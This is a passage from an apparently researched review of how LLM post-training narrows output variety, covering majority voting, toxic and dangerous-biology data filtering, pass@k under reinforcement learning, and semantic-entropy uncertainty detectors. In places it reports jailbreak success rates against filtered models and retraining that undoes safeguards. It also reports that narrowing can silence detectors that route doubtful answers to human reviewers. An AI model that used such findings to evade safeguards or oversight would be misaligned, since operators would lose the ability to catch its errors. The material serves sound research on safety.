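The share of lost variety that was error can't be calculated for tasks with no agreed set of correct answers, and some of the largest losses were on such tasks. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested issues, the final Think and Instruct models each lost 78% of the base model's variety. Another AI model that compared pairs of answers chose the Think model's over the base model's 94% of the time. Some of the lost variety was surely bad writing, but the 78% can't be divided into errors and acceptable views.

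In a test for contradictions, the Think model's answers on PRISM still tended to contradict one another, though slightly less than the base model's, while the Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model was expressing different positions or being incoherent.

On summaries of XSum, a set of news articles, the Think model lost 80% of the base model's variety, slightly more than on PRISM. Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, which gives a clue to what was lost. This did not restore variety in maths. They reported that it did not do so on any other task either, but their detailed results show a large recovery on summaries. For posts from the discussion site Reddit, the average distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35.

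Without reasoning, the Think model's summaries of Reddit posts regained variety but got worse. The judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38% with reasoning. Much of the recovered variety may therefore have been error. This is some of the study's better evidence for the benign view, although the paper does not present it that way.

### When the commonest answer is wrong

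One practical use of variety is majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is used. If a model chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 15 independent attempts is right about 79% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 21% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the small gain to the Think model's near-identical answers. However, the Think model could have gained at most 7 points, and it was far more accurate with one answer than the base model was with 16.

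The researchers also compared two models with the same accuracy, about 49%, on a set of algebra problems. An RL-Zero model gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model with its reasoning switched off gained 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and the researchers think this explains its larger gain. The spread of the wrong answers would be a more direct explanation, because correct solutions all count as votes for the same answer, however differently they are written. The right answer can win with well under half the votes if the errors are scattered among many wrong answers, but it needs more than half if the errors all agree.

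TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The Think model lost 79% of the base model's variety on it, and voting lowered the accuracy of every model in the study. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the most common answer is often the misconception, so voting selects it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the same problem on hard science questions, where extra samples reinforce the model's most likely answer when it is wrong.

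Karouzos and colleagues also argue that narrowing makes this worse, but the voting results give little support for that. Voting lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for the Think model and 1.4 for the base model. The largest drop, 4 points, was in an RL-Zero model that had kept almost all of the base model's variety on these questions. Single-answer accuracy was only 7% to 12% throughout, so small differences may not mean much.

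A better sign of harm is how often at least one of the 16 answers was right. On TruthfulQA this fell from 28.5% of questions for the base model to 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct. Some correct answers that the base model gave occasionally had become too rare to appear. On the two harder maths sets the measure rose, for example from 50% to 60% for Think on geometry. No voting rule can select a correct answer that was never sampled, and *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found a correct answer among 16 samples in only 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong.

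### Very rare answers were outside both studies

Neither study was designed to detect behaviours that occur once in a thousand responses. Lake and colleagues took five samples per question, and even a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses has only a 5% chance of appearing in five samples. They also set the temperature to 0.5, which makes unlikely words even rarer.

Karouzos and colleagues took 16 samples at a temperature of 0.6. They also used a common setting that keeps only the most likely words at each step, just enough to cover 95% of the probability. With this setting, if a model would normally answer "yes" 99% of the time and "no" 1% of the time, "no" could never appear. They used the same settings for every model, so the comparisons are fair, but the results mostly concern the variety of fairly common answers. The tasks also measured whether answers were correct or well written,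 so we can learn little from them about how often a model produced insults or dangerous instructions.

The tests covered only one model size, and larger models may lose more variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that the loss from supervised training gets worse as models grow. Similarity measures can also miss some patterns. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories became more alike in their emotional arcs and types of opening even when the training method was meant to preserve variety.

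The study also covers only one course of post-training, while the worry about recursive training concerns many generations. The split between error and residual narrowing would probably change over that time. By the end of training, the Think model's GSM8K answers had an average distance of 0.051 overall and 0.050 among the correct ones. Errors were adding almost no variety by then, so any sizeable further loss would have to come from correct answers becoming more alike.

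Finally, an average distance cannot show which perspectives a model has lost. On PRISM, the fall from 0.41 to 0.09 could reflect the loss of incoherent rants, of a religious minority's view, or of different ways to phrase the same opinion. Finding out would require a list of the views that people hold on each question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes using such a list to measure the share of those views that a model expresses and the share of the model's views that people hold. If people hold five views and a model expresses four, three of which are on the list, it scores 60% on the first measure and 75% on the second. Post-training that removed only the view that isn't on the list would raise the second score to 100% and leave the first unchanged.

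## Does a model need harmful examples in order to avoid harm?

A model trained on racist abuse can learn both to produce it and to recognise it. Removing the abuse from the training data may weaken both abilities. In that case, losing rare harmful behaviours would improve safety less than it appears to, because it may be hard to stop a model from insulting people if it can't tell what an insult is.

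Researchers have tested this by removing harmful text from pretraining data or adding more. The results so far depend on the kind of harm. Some exposure seems to help models avoid toxic language, such as insults, slurs and threats, but dangerous technical knowledge seems better left out.

### Early attempts to remove toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected text. They scored documents for likely toxicity using Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at identifying it, even after further training on that task. The models best at identifying it were trained on data with the *least* toxic documents removed.

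Filtering out toxic text also hurt unrelated question answering. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data and lowered the average score by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may be the cause. But their quality filter slightly raised scores while removing 54% of the data, so what a filter removes seems to matter more than how much.

The models lost fairly little of their ability to recognise toxicity. Books were the most toxic source in one of the two datasets, and leaving them out reduced toxic output by about 6% and toxicity identification by about 1%.

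Detoxification can also make a model worse at predicting harmless language. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and measured its perplexity on tweets that weren't toxic. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English, but 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and another method at a strong setting increased that ratio to almost 400.

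Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Annotators often mistake African-American English for abuse, and abusive comments often name the minorities they target. Methods that learn from those labels therefore steer the model away from the dialect and the identity words as well as the abuse. Xu and colleagues altered GPT-2 after its original pretraining. But a survey, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), reports that *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found harm to minority groups from detoxifying the training data.

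### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output straight after pretraining, but developers now rarely release models in that state. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether toxic training data might make a model easier to control in post-training.

Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The paper defines the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

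E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

Here v_i is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. E_i is 0 if that direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity overlaps heavily with an unrelated concept, suppressing toxicity will also damage that concept.

The team first trained tiny networks that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and they moved closer to the average as they became more common. This suggests that losing tails has a drawback that counting outputs would not reveal, since a concept that is rare in training may be harder to adjust separately later.

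For the main experiment, they used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They pretrained it on a fixed amount of C4, a set of filtered web pages, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each level.

The models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity, as Longpre and colleagues had found. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations were also more accurate for models trained with 25% 4chan text than for those trained with none. The average gain was only about 0.9 percentage points, but the classifiers reached high accuracy on more parts of the network, and those parts matter most for steering.

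Before post-training, the models trained on 4chan text were more toxic. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, the average toxicity of the responses was 41.4 out of 100 with no 4chan text and 49.5 with 10% 4chan text. On Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains sentence openings likely to draw out toxic text, it rose from 31.2 to 46.1. Toxicity kept rising as the share of 4chan text increased to 20%.

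The order reversed once the researchers tried to control the models. When instructed to be respectful, the clean model scored 32.1 on ToxiGen and the 10% model scored 29.1. The gap was much larger with activation steering, which pushes the activations away from the toxic direction as the model writes. At the weakest steering setting, the clean model scored 36.3 and the 10% model 16.3, with almost the same prediction error on ordinary text.

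The table shows average toxicity after two more common kinds of post-training: supervised training on example answers, and preference training.

| Post-training and test | 0% 4chan | 10% 4chan | 20% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ToxiGen | 39.3 | 37.6 | 38.2 |
| Supervised, Real Toxicity Prompts | 28.0 | 25.8 | 26.4 |
| Preference, ToxiGen | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| Preference, Real Toxicity Prompts | 29.7 | 13.0 | 16.0 |

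Exposure to harmful examples helped preference training a great deal and supervised training only a little. The benefit was smaller at 20% exposure than at 10%, and the same was true for steering. Li and colleagues call 10% the sweet spot for their small models and advise other developers to find the best level for their own.

Strong steering had the largest effect, cutting the 10% model's ToxiGen score to 2.6. But it also raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, nearly doubling its perplexity from about 14 to 25.

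The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. The team added adversarial text to 200 harmful requests to try to make the models comply. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model, a difference of 15 requests, which could be due to chance. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time on both, so exposure alone gave no protection.

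4chan posts are also not very rare when they make up 10% of the training data. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports that about 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents counted as toxic on Perspective's scale, and *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) found a similar 4.1% in its own corpus. A 5% share of 4chan text lowered the ToxiGen score after preference training from 38.9 to 33.9, so more ordinary amounts may help too. But the experiment provides little evidence on whether a few toxic examples in a million would be worth keeping.

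### Leaving out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach with dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A few hundred steps of retraining can usually undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining, so the team tried to prevent the models from learning the knowledge in the first place.

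The researchers used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the relevant biology. The strict filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining set. In the final stage of pretraining, a milder version passed flagged documents to a classifier and removed only those it labelled as being about dangerous topics. The models all had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, whether or not their data was filtered.

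The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

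The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

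A determined attacker could run more than 10,000 training steps quite cheaply. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, and note that WMDP's data and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering removed the knowledge, but the models could still use it when it was supplied in the prompt. The researchers prepared 1,000 biology questions, each of which a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular paper, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence worked against retraining combined with an abstract in the prompt. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore use any dangerous facts it found, though its user could have run the same search without it.

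### Recognising harm and knowing how to cause it

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering seems to work for biology but not for toxicity. Toxicity is a tendency to behave in a certain way and requires no precise knowledge, whereas a laboratory method depends on exact facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. On this account, training on harmful examples may help when a model has to recognise harmful content, while filtering them out may help when the knowledge itself is dangerous.

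A model without dangerous knowledge still needs to recognise dangerous requests if its developer wants it to refuse them rather than make up an answer. Rathi and Radford tested whether such a model can do this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their most effective method removed individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

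The filtered models could still recognise medicine. A simple classifier using their activations could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's. After training to refuse health questions, the model whose training data had medical words removed refused such questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Removing whole documents worked much worse, and the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

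Rathi and Radford think the model learns to refuse whatever is unfamiliar. Refusing the unfamiliar wouldn't work for toxicity, because an insult can consist entirely of words the model has often seen in harmless sentences. Their explanation fits the results on both sides of the question.

The filtered models also seem to recognise medical text only crudely. In a further test, they had trouble telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A model like this could refuse every medical question, but it would struggle to refuse only the dangerous ones. The same would probably apply to a biology model that had to help with vaccines but not with weapons. Filtering can therefore remove know-how and leave some ability to recognise the subject, but it doesn't preserve the ability to make fine distinctions within that subject.

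Models can also work out some of what a filter has removed. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They counted it as safe to say that drug B leads to heart failure, since a patient might need to know, but unsafe to answer a request for something that causes heart failure. They removed all the unsafe examples before pretraining a small model, then trained it to refuse harmful requests. Because the model could reverse the facts it had learned, attackers could still get harmful answers 31% of the time by writing the start of its reply, and 43% of the time after some harmless retraining.

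When the researchers removed every mention of a harmful effect, the attacks almost never worked, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. They got a better result by using the first filter and adding a short "safe" or "unsafe" label after each passage. The two attacks then succeeded 7.6% and 2.2% of the time, and accuracy was 75%.

This suggests that information about what is harmful may be more useful to a model than raw examples of harm. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined filtering with similar labels, rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, and turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses. The success rate of attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. But O'Brien and colleagues later found that versions of these models didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones.

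*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that discussion of misbehaving AI in the pretraining data can also make a model misbehave more, and that the effects of such data persist through post-training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model can comply with a request while internally representing it as harmful, so recognising harm does not guarantee a refusal. Toxic examples are therefore useful only if post-training teaches the model to hold back when it recognises harm, and anyone who can skip or undo that training gets a more toxic model.

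### Filtering is not blind loss

The benefits of filtering don't show that losing rare behaviours at random is good for safety, because filtering removes chosen material, while drift removes whatever happens to be rare. O'Brien and colleagues chose which knowledge to remove, built a list of terms to find it, and then checked that the knowledge was gone and that other abilities remained. If they had removed the same share of documents (8.4%) at random, about 92% of the dangerous ones would have stayed in the training set.

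Drift might eventually remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology too, and that loss could be just as hard to reverse. But drift could also remove the examples a model needs to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

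## What happens to rare correct answers and signs of doubt?

Post-training can remove two kinds of valuable rare output. One is a correct answer to a question the model usually gets wrong. The other is an answer that differs from the model's usual one, which can show a user that the model doesn't know.

Pass@k measures how easily a rare correct answer can be found. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

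pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A correct answer that a model gives 5% of the time has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples. For one that it gives 0.5% of the time, the chance is only 8%. With 256 samples, the chance rises to almost 100% for the first answer and 72% for the second.

Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, can rise while pass@k falls for larger k. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

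### Base models overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in many models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer or tests each piece of code, and rewards the correct ones. For maths, they compared base and trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and of several Alibaba Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested models on programming and questions about images.

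The trained models did better than the base models with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points with 128 samples. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples (pass@256) fell steadily.

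Raising a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's did little to recover the lost answers, so the loss was not simply due to less random output.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The trained model beat its base model at every k, which suggests that post-training can add answers when they come from outside the model. This may be why the Think version of Olmo 3, which also learned from stronger models, gained on the harder maths sets.

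They conclude that reinforcement learning makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent and adds no new ones. The evidence that it adds no new ones is thinner. On AIME 2024, a US school maths competition, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model could not. But the test of whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions used only two problems.

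*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some support. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and solved afterwards. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. But the correct answers were not especially rare, since a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average.

On easy tasks, models may lose few rare correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that all 13 of their Olmo models solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), even though some solved barely half on the first attempt.

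### Were the extra successes guesses?

At large k, a model can reach the right final answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. They used it to compare DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained model that Yue and colleagues had also tested, with its base model. The base model overtook the trained model on the ordinary measure as K increased, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every K up to 1,024.

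They also give a reason why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. If α is greater than β, correct reasoning earns more reward on average, so training makes it more common. The proof assumes that some samples succeed and others fail. It covers only the total probability of correct reasoning, so one correct method could still replace another.

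Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked some solutions by hand. They looked at the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, the model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

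The hand checks covered few problems, while Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to assess the reasoning. They checked some of its assessments manually, but these could still be biased towards the tidier style of trained models. They also cite a study in which a trained model kept its lead at large k on recent programming problems, so guesswork can't be the only reason for the conflicting results.

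### How training crowds out correct answers

Two equally good answers can compete with each other during training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that chooses from a fixed list of outcomes. If p_i is the probability of outcome *i* and a_i is its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward), then

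d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Two correct answers with the same reward have the same advantage. But the equation multiplies that advantage by the answer's probability, so the more common answer gets a larger update.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 10% of the time, another 5% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. According to the equation, by the time the wrong answer has fallen to about 9%, the first correct answer has risen to about 80% and the second to about 11%. With more training, the second answer declines, but much more slowly than in the exponential collapse that the paper describes, because both correct answers' advantages shrink towards zero as the errors disappear.

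Sinha and colleagues propose dividing the reward for each outcome by how often that outcome occurs. In a simple grid world with four equally good destinations, an agent trained the ordinary way ended up going to only one, while an agent trained with this change reached all four.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model stops solving some problems because training continues on others that it can already solve. Crowding out within a single problem doesn't explain this loss. Standard training samples about eight answers per problem. If the model succeeds one time in eight, its pass@256 (the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct) is already almost 100%, so more training on that problem can barely improve it. But the training still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most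 often, and this can affect other problems because the same network has to solve them too.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 rounds. Between rounds 5 and 20, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model had lost some of its rare correct solutions during the extra training.

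A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts may still have a very low success rate on it. With a true success rate of 0.5%, for example, it would succeed at least once in eight attempts about 4% of the time, but at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) only 72% of the time. Chen and colleagues' training method allows for this uncertainty and still attributes about 97% of the potential gain to problems where all eight attempts failed. It therefore concentrates on those problems and makes the failed answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers.

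The table shows pass@256 before training, after standard reinforcement learning, and after this selective training.

| Benchmark | Base model | Standard training | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Selective training also raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 75.6%, although the best standard method reached 77.5%. The large gain on AIME is three problems out of 30. The other results are more persuasive because they show that a model can become much more accurate without losing coverage. Stopping training early also recovered part of the lost coverage.

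### Can reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During standard training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Overall pass@k can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems.

It is harder to establish whether those gains were new. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The paper includes an analysis of sampling noise, but for any single problem, we can't tell from 256 failures whether the model is unable to solve it or just solves it very rarely.

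The same difficulty affects results from much larger models. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to models of up to a trillion parameters, found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while ordinary accuracy kept improving. It describes the early phase as an expansion of what the model can solve, but later calls the knowledge gained in pretraining a "rigid upper bound". Both can be true if early training makes extremely rare solutions common enough to appear within 1,024 attempts.

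The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a current consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task. The training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but it may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the model's ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise recommends sharpening on easy problems and preserving variety on borderline ones.

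The claim that ordinary training often loses some rare correct answers seems to have held up well, at least for models small enough for researchers to test repeatedly. The stronger claim, that reinforcement learning can only reshuffle existing solutions, seems unproven and may be impossible to test by sampling.

How well a model performs after reinforcement learning also depends on the variety it had beforehand. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on artificial problems to reason forwards from the start, backwards from the goal, or either way at random. After reinforcement learning, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% accuracy on harder problems and the backward-only model at about 50%. The mixed model did better because it could learn which strategy suited which problem. It could not have learned this if earlier training had removed one of the strategies.

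### A rare correct answer needs someone to recognise it

Researchers use an answer key to calculate pass@k. Users usually don't have one, so sixteen answers that include only one correct answer may be no more useful to them than a single wrong one.

Majority voting doesn't help recover rare correct answers, because it picks the most common answer even when that answer is wrong, as it often was on TruthfulQA. For this reason, Yue and colleagues did not use voting to measure what a model can solve. Losing a correct answer that appears only 5% of the time would usually make no difference to someone who relies on votes.

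Losing rare correct answers would matter a great deal to someone with a verifier, a method for checking whether an answer is correct. A programmer can run tests, and a proof checker can examine each step of a formal proof. With a perfect verifier, the user's chance of success equals pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If the model gives the correct answer 5% of the time, the user has a 56% chance of finding it in 16 samples.

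Imperfect verifiers are much less helpful when correct answers are very rare, so rarer answers require a more reliable verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are correct, but if it is right 0.5% of the time, only about 9% are.

Good verifiers are also scarcest where answers are hardest to judge. *Ring-Zero* used another language model to compare each response with a reference answer, because simple matching became unreliable as the problems grew harder. This works in training, when the developer already knows the answer, but a doctor who wants to know whether one unusual diagnosis out of sixteen is right has no reference answer to compare it with.

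### When disagreement disappears

Even without a verifier, a rare answer can be a useful warning. If a model gives several different answers to the same factual question, at least some must be wrong, and the user should probably check.

Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. Farquhar and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2024 as a way to detect invented facts. The method samples several answers and groups them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If p_c is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy in bits is

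H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Suppose a user asks a model ten times when a bridge opened. If six answers give 1932, three give 1930 and one gives 1929, the entropy of the answers is about 1.3 bits. If all ten are different, it is 3.3 bits. If all ten give 1932, the entropy is zero, even if the bridge opened in 1940. The method measures disagreement, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

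Moderate narrowing can suddenly remove the warning that disagreement between samples provides. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the chance that ten samples all repeat it is only 0.6%. If post-training raises the answer's frequency to 95%, that chance becomes 60%, and at 99% it becomes 90%. An operator who sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer would then send fewer and could easily conclude that the model had improved.

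A more accurate model should disagree with itself less, so greater agreement among its answers sometimes means it has improved. Agreement is dangerous when the answers converge but are still wrong.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often this kind of detector gives no signal. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, all ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the post-trained version. On the full set of 790 questions, the post-trained version's figure was 40%. In a smaller test, 38% of questions still had a single group at a temperature of 1.5.

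The size of the effect depended heavily on how developers trained the model. In one series based on Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after supervised training and 4.0% after preference training. In Tulu 3, based on Llama 3.1 8B, it ended at only 0.5%, so post-training does not have to stop the detector from working.

The exact figures may be unreliable. They come from a single independent researcher, who used compressed versions of the models. The paper's results for 200-token answers also conflict, with 8% in a test of 50 questions and 33.5% in a test of 200 questions. The main measure groups answers by shared pairs of letters, so it would put "this is safe" and "this is not safe" in the same group.

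Liu also tried grouping answers with models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, which is closer to the original method. Semantic entropy then scored about 51% on the usual measure for a detector, the chance that it assigns more uncertainty to a random wrong answer than to a random right one. Guessing would score 50%. However, TruthfulQA is a particularly hard test because its questions tend to draw the same misconception each time they are asked.

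### Can other signals replace it?

One alternative is token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens as it writes. It can be calculated from a single answer. Preference training reduced token entropy less than it reduced disagreement between answers, and the final model in the Mistral series kept 66% of the base model's token entropy. But high token entropy need not mean doubt about a fact, since a model may split its probability between "opened in" and "dates from" while giving nearly all of it to the wrong year.

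Liu's results for token entropy varied by subject. On GSM8K, token entropy scored up to 72%, and if the model answered only the half of the problems with the lowest entropy, its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%. On TruthfulQA, the score was between 52% and 60%, depending on how the answers were marked, and in half of the question categories the model tended to be more certain when it was wrong than when it was right.

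Measuring the length of the answer worked better on GSM8K, scoring 85%, probably because wrong solutions tend to be longer. Length did not help with factual questions.

Asking the model about its confidence has so far given modest results. In the P(True) method, the model judges whether its own answer is true, and the detector uses the probability the model assigns to "true". The method scored 61% on GSM8K, below token entropy. Liu cites other work in which post-training improved the confidence that models state in words, and limits the paper's conclusion to sampling-based methods. Stated confidence may therefore survive narrowing, but this is weak evidence that it can replace disagreement.

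Detectors that read a model's internal activations look more promising. Liu reports scores of about 88% and 90% for two of them, HALT and HalluShift, though these come from the detectors' own papers and are not directly comparable with the other scores. These detectors also need access to the activations, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have.

Developers can also keep the base model and use its answers, which still vary, to detect uncertainty. Some newer methods train a small predictor to estimate how much a model's answers would disagree, which avoids sampling ten answers each time. Liu suggests training such predictors on the base model's answers. This would show where the base model was uncertain, but it could also raise false alarms about questions that post-training had taught the model to answer correctly.

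## When is the loss of a minority view a safety problem?

Preference training can almost eliminate a view from a model's answers even if 40% of people hold it and nobody thinks it harmful. This is a safety problem if those people know about a danger that the majority overlooks, or if the model can no longer explain their view when asked. But some minority views are dangerous, and on some questions a model should give everyone the same answer.

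### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer *y* a score, r(y). The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as (the reference model). The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training tries to maximise

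average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model's distribution over answers, π_ref is the reference model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r(y)/β), so a small β magnifies every difference in reward.

Reward models usually represent the odds that people prefer answer A to answer B as exp(r(A) − r(B)). If 60% prefer A, the odds are 1.5 and the reward gap is ln 1.5. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

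*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this rule for two answers and reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model would give answer A, again starting from an even split.

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
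| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the near-total loss of minority preferences under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "preference collapse". They attribute it mainly to the reference model. Even at β = 1, an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time rises only to 1.5% if 60% of people prefer it. A skewed starting point can therefore suppress a majority's preference as well as a minority's. In an appendix on small values of β, they note that at β = 0.1 any answer with more than 70% support is given more than 99% of the time.

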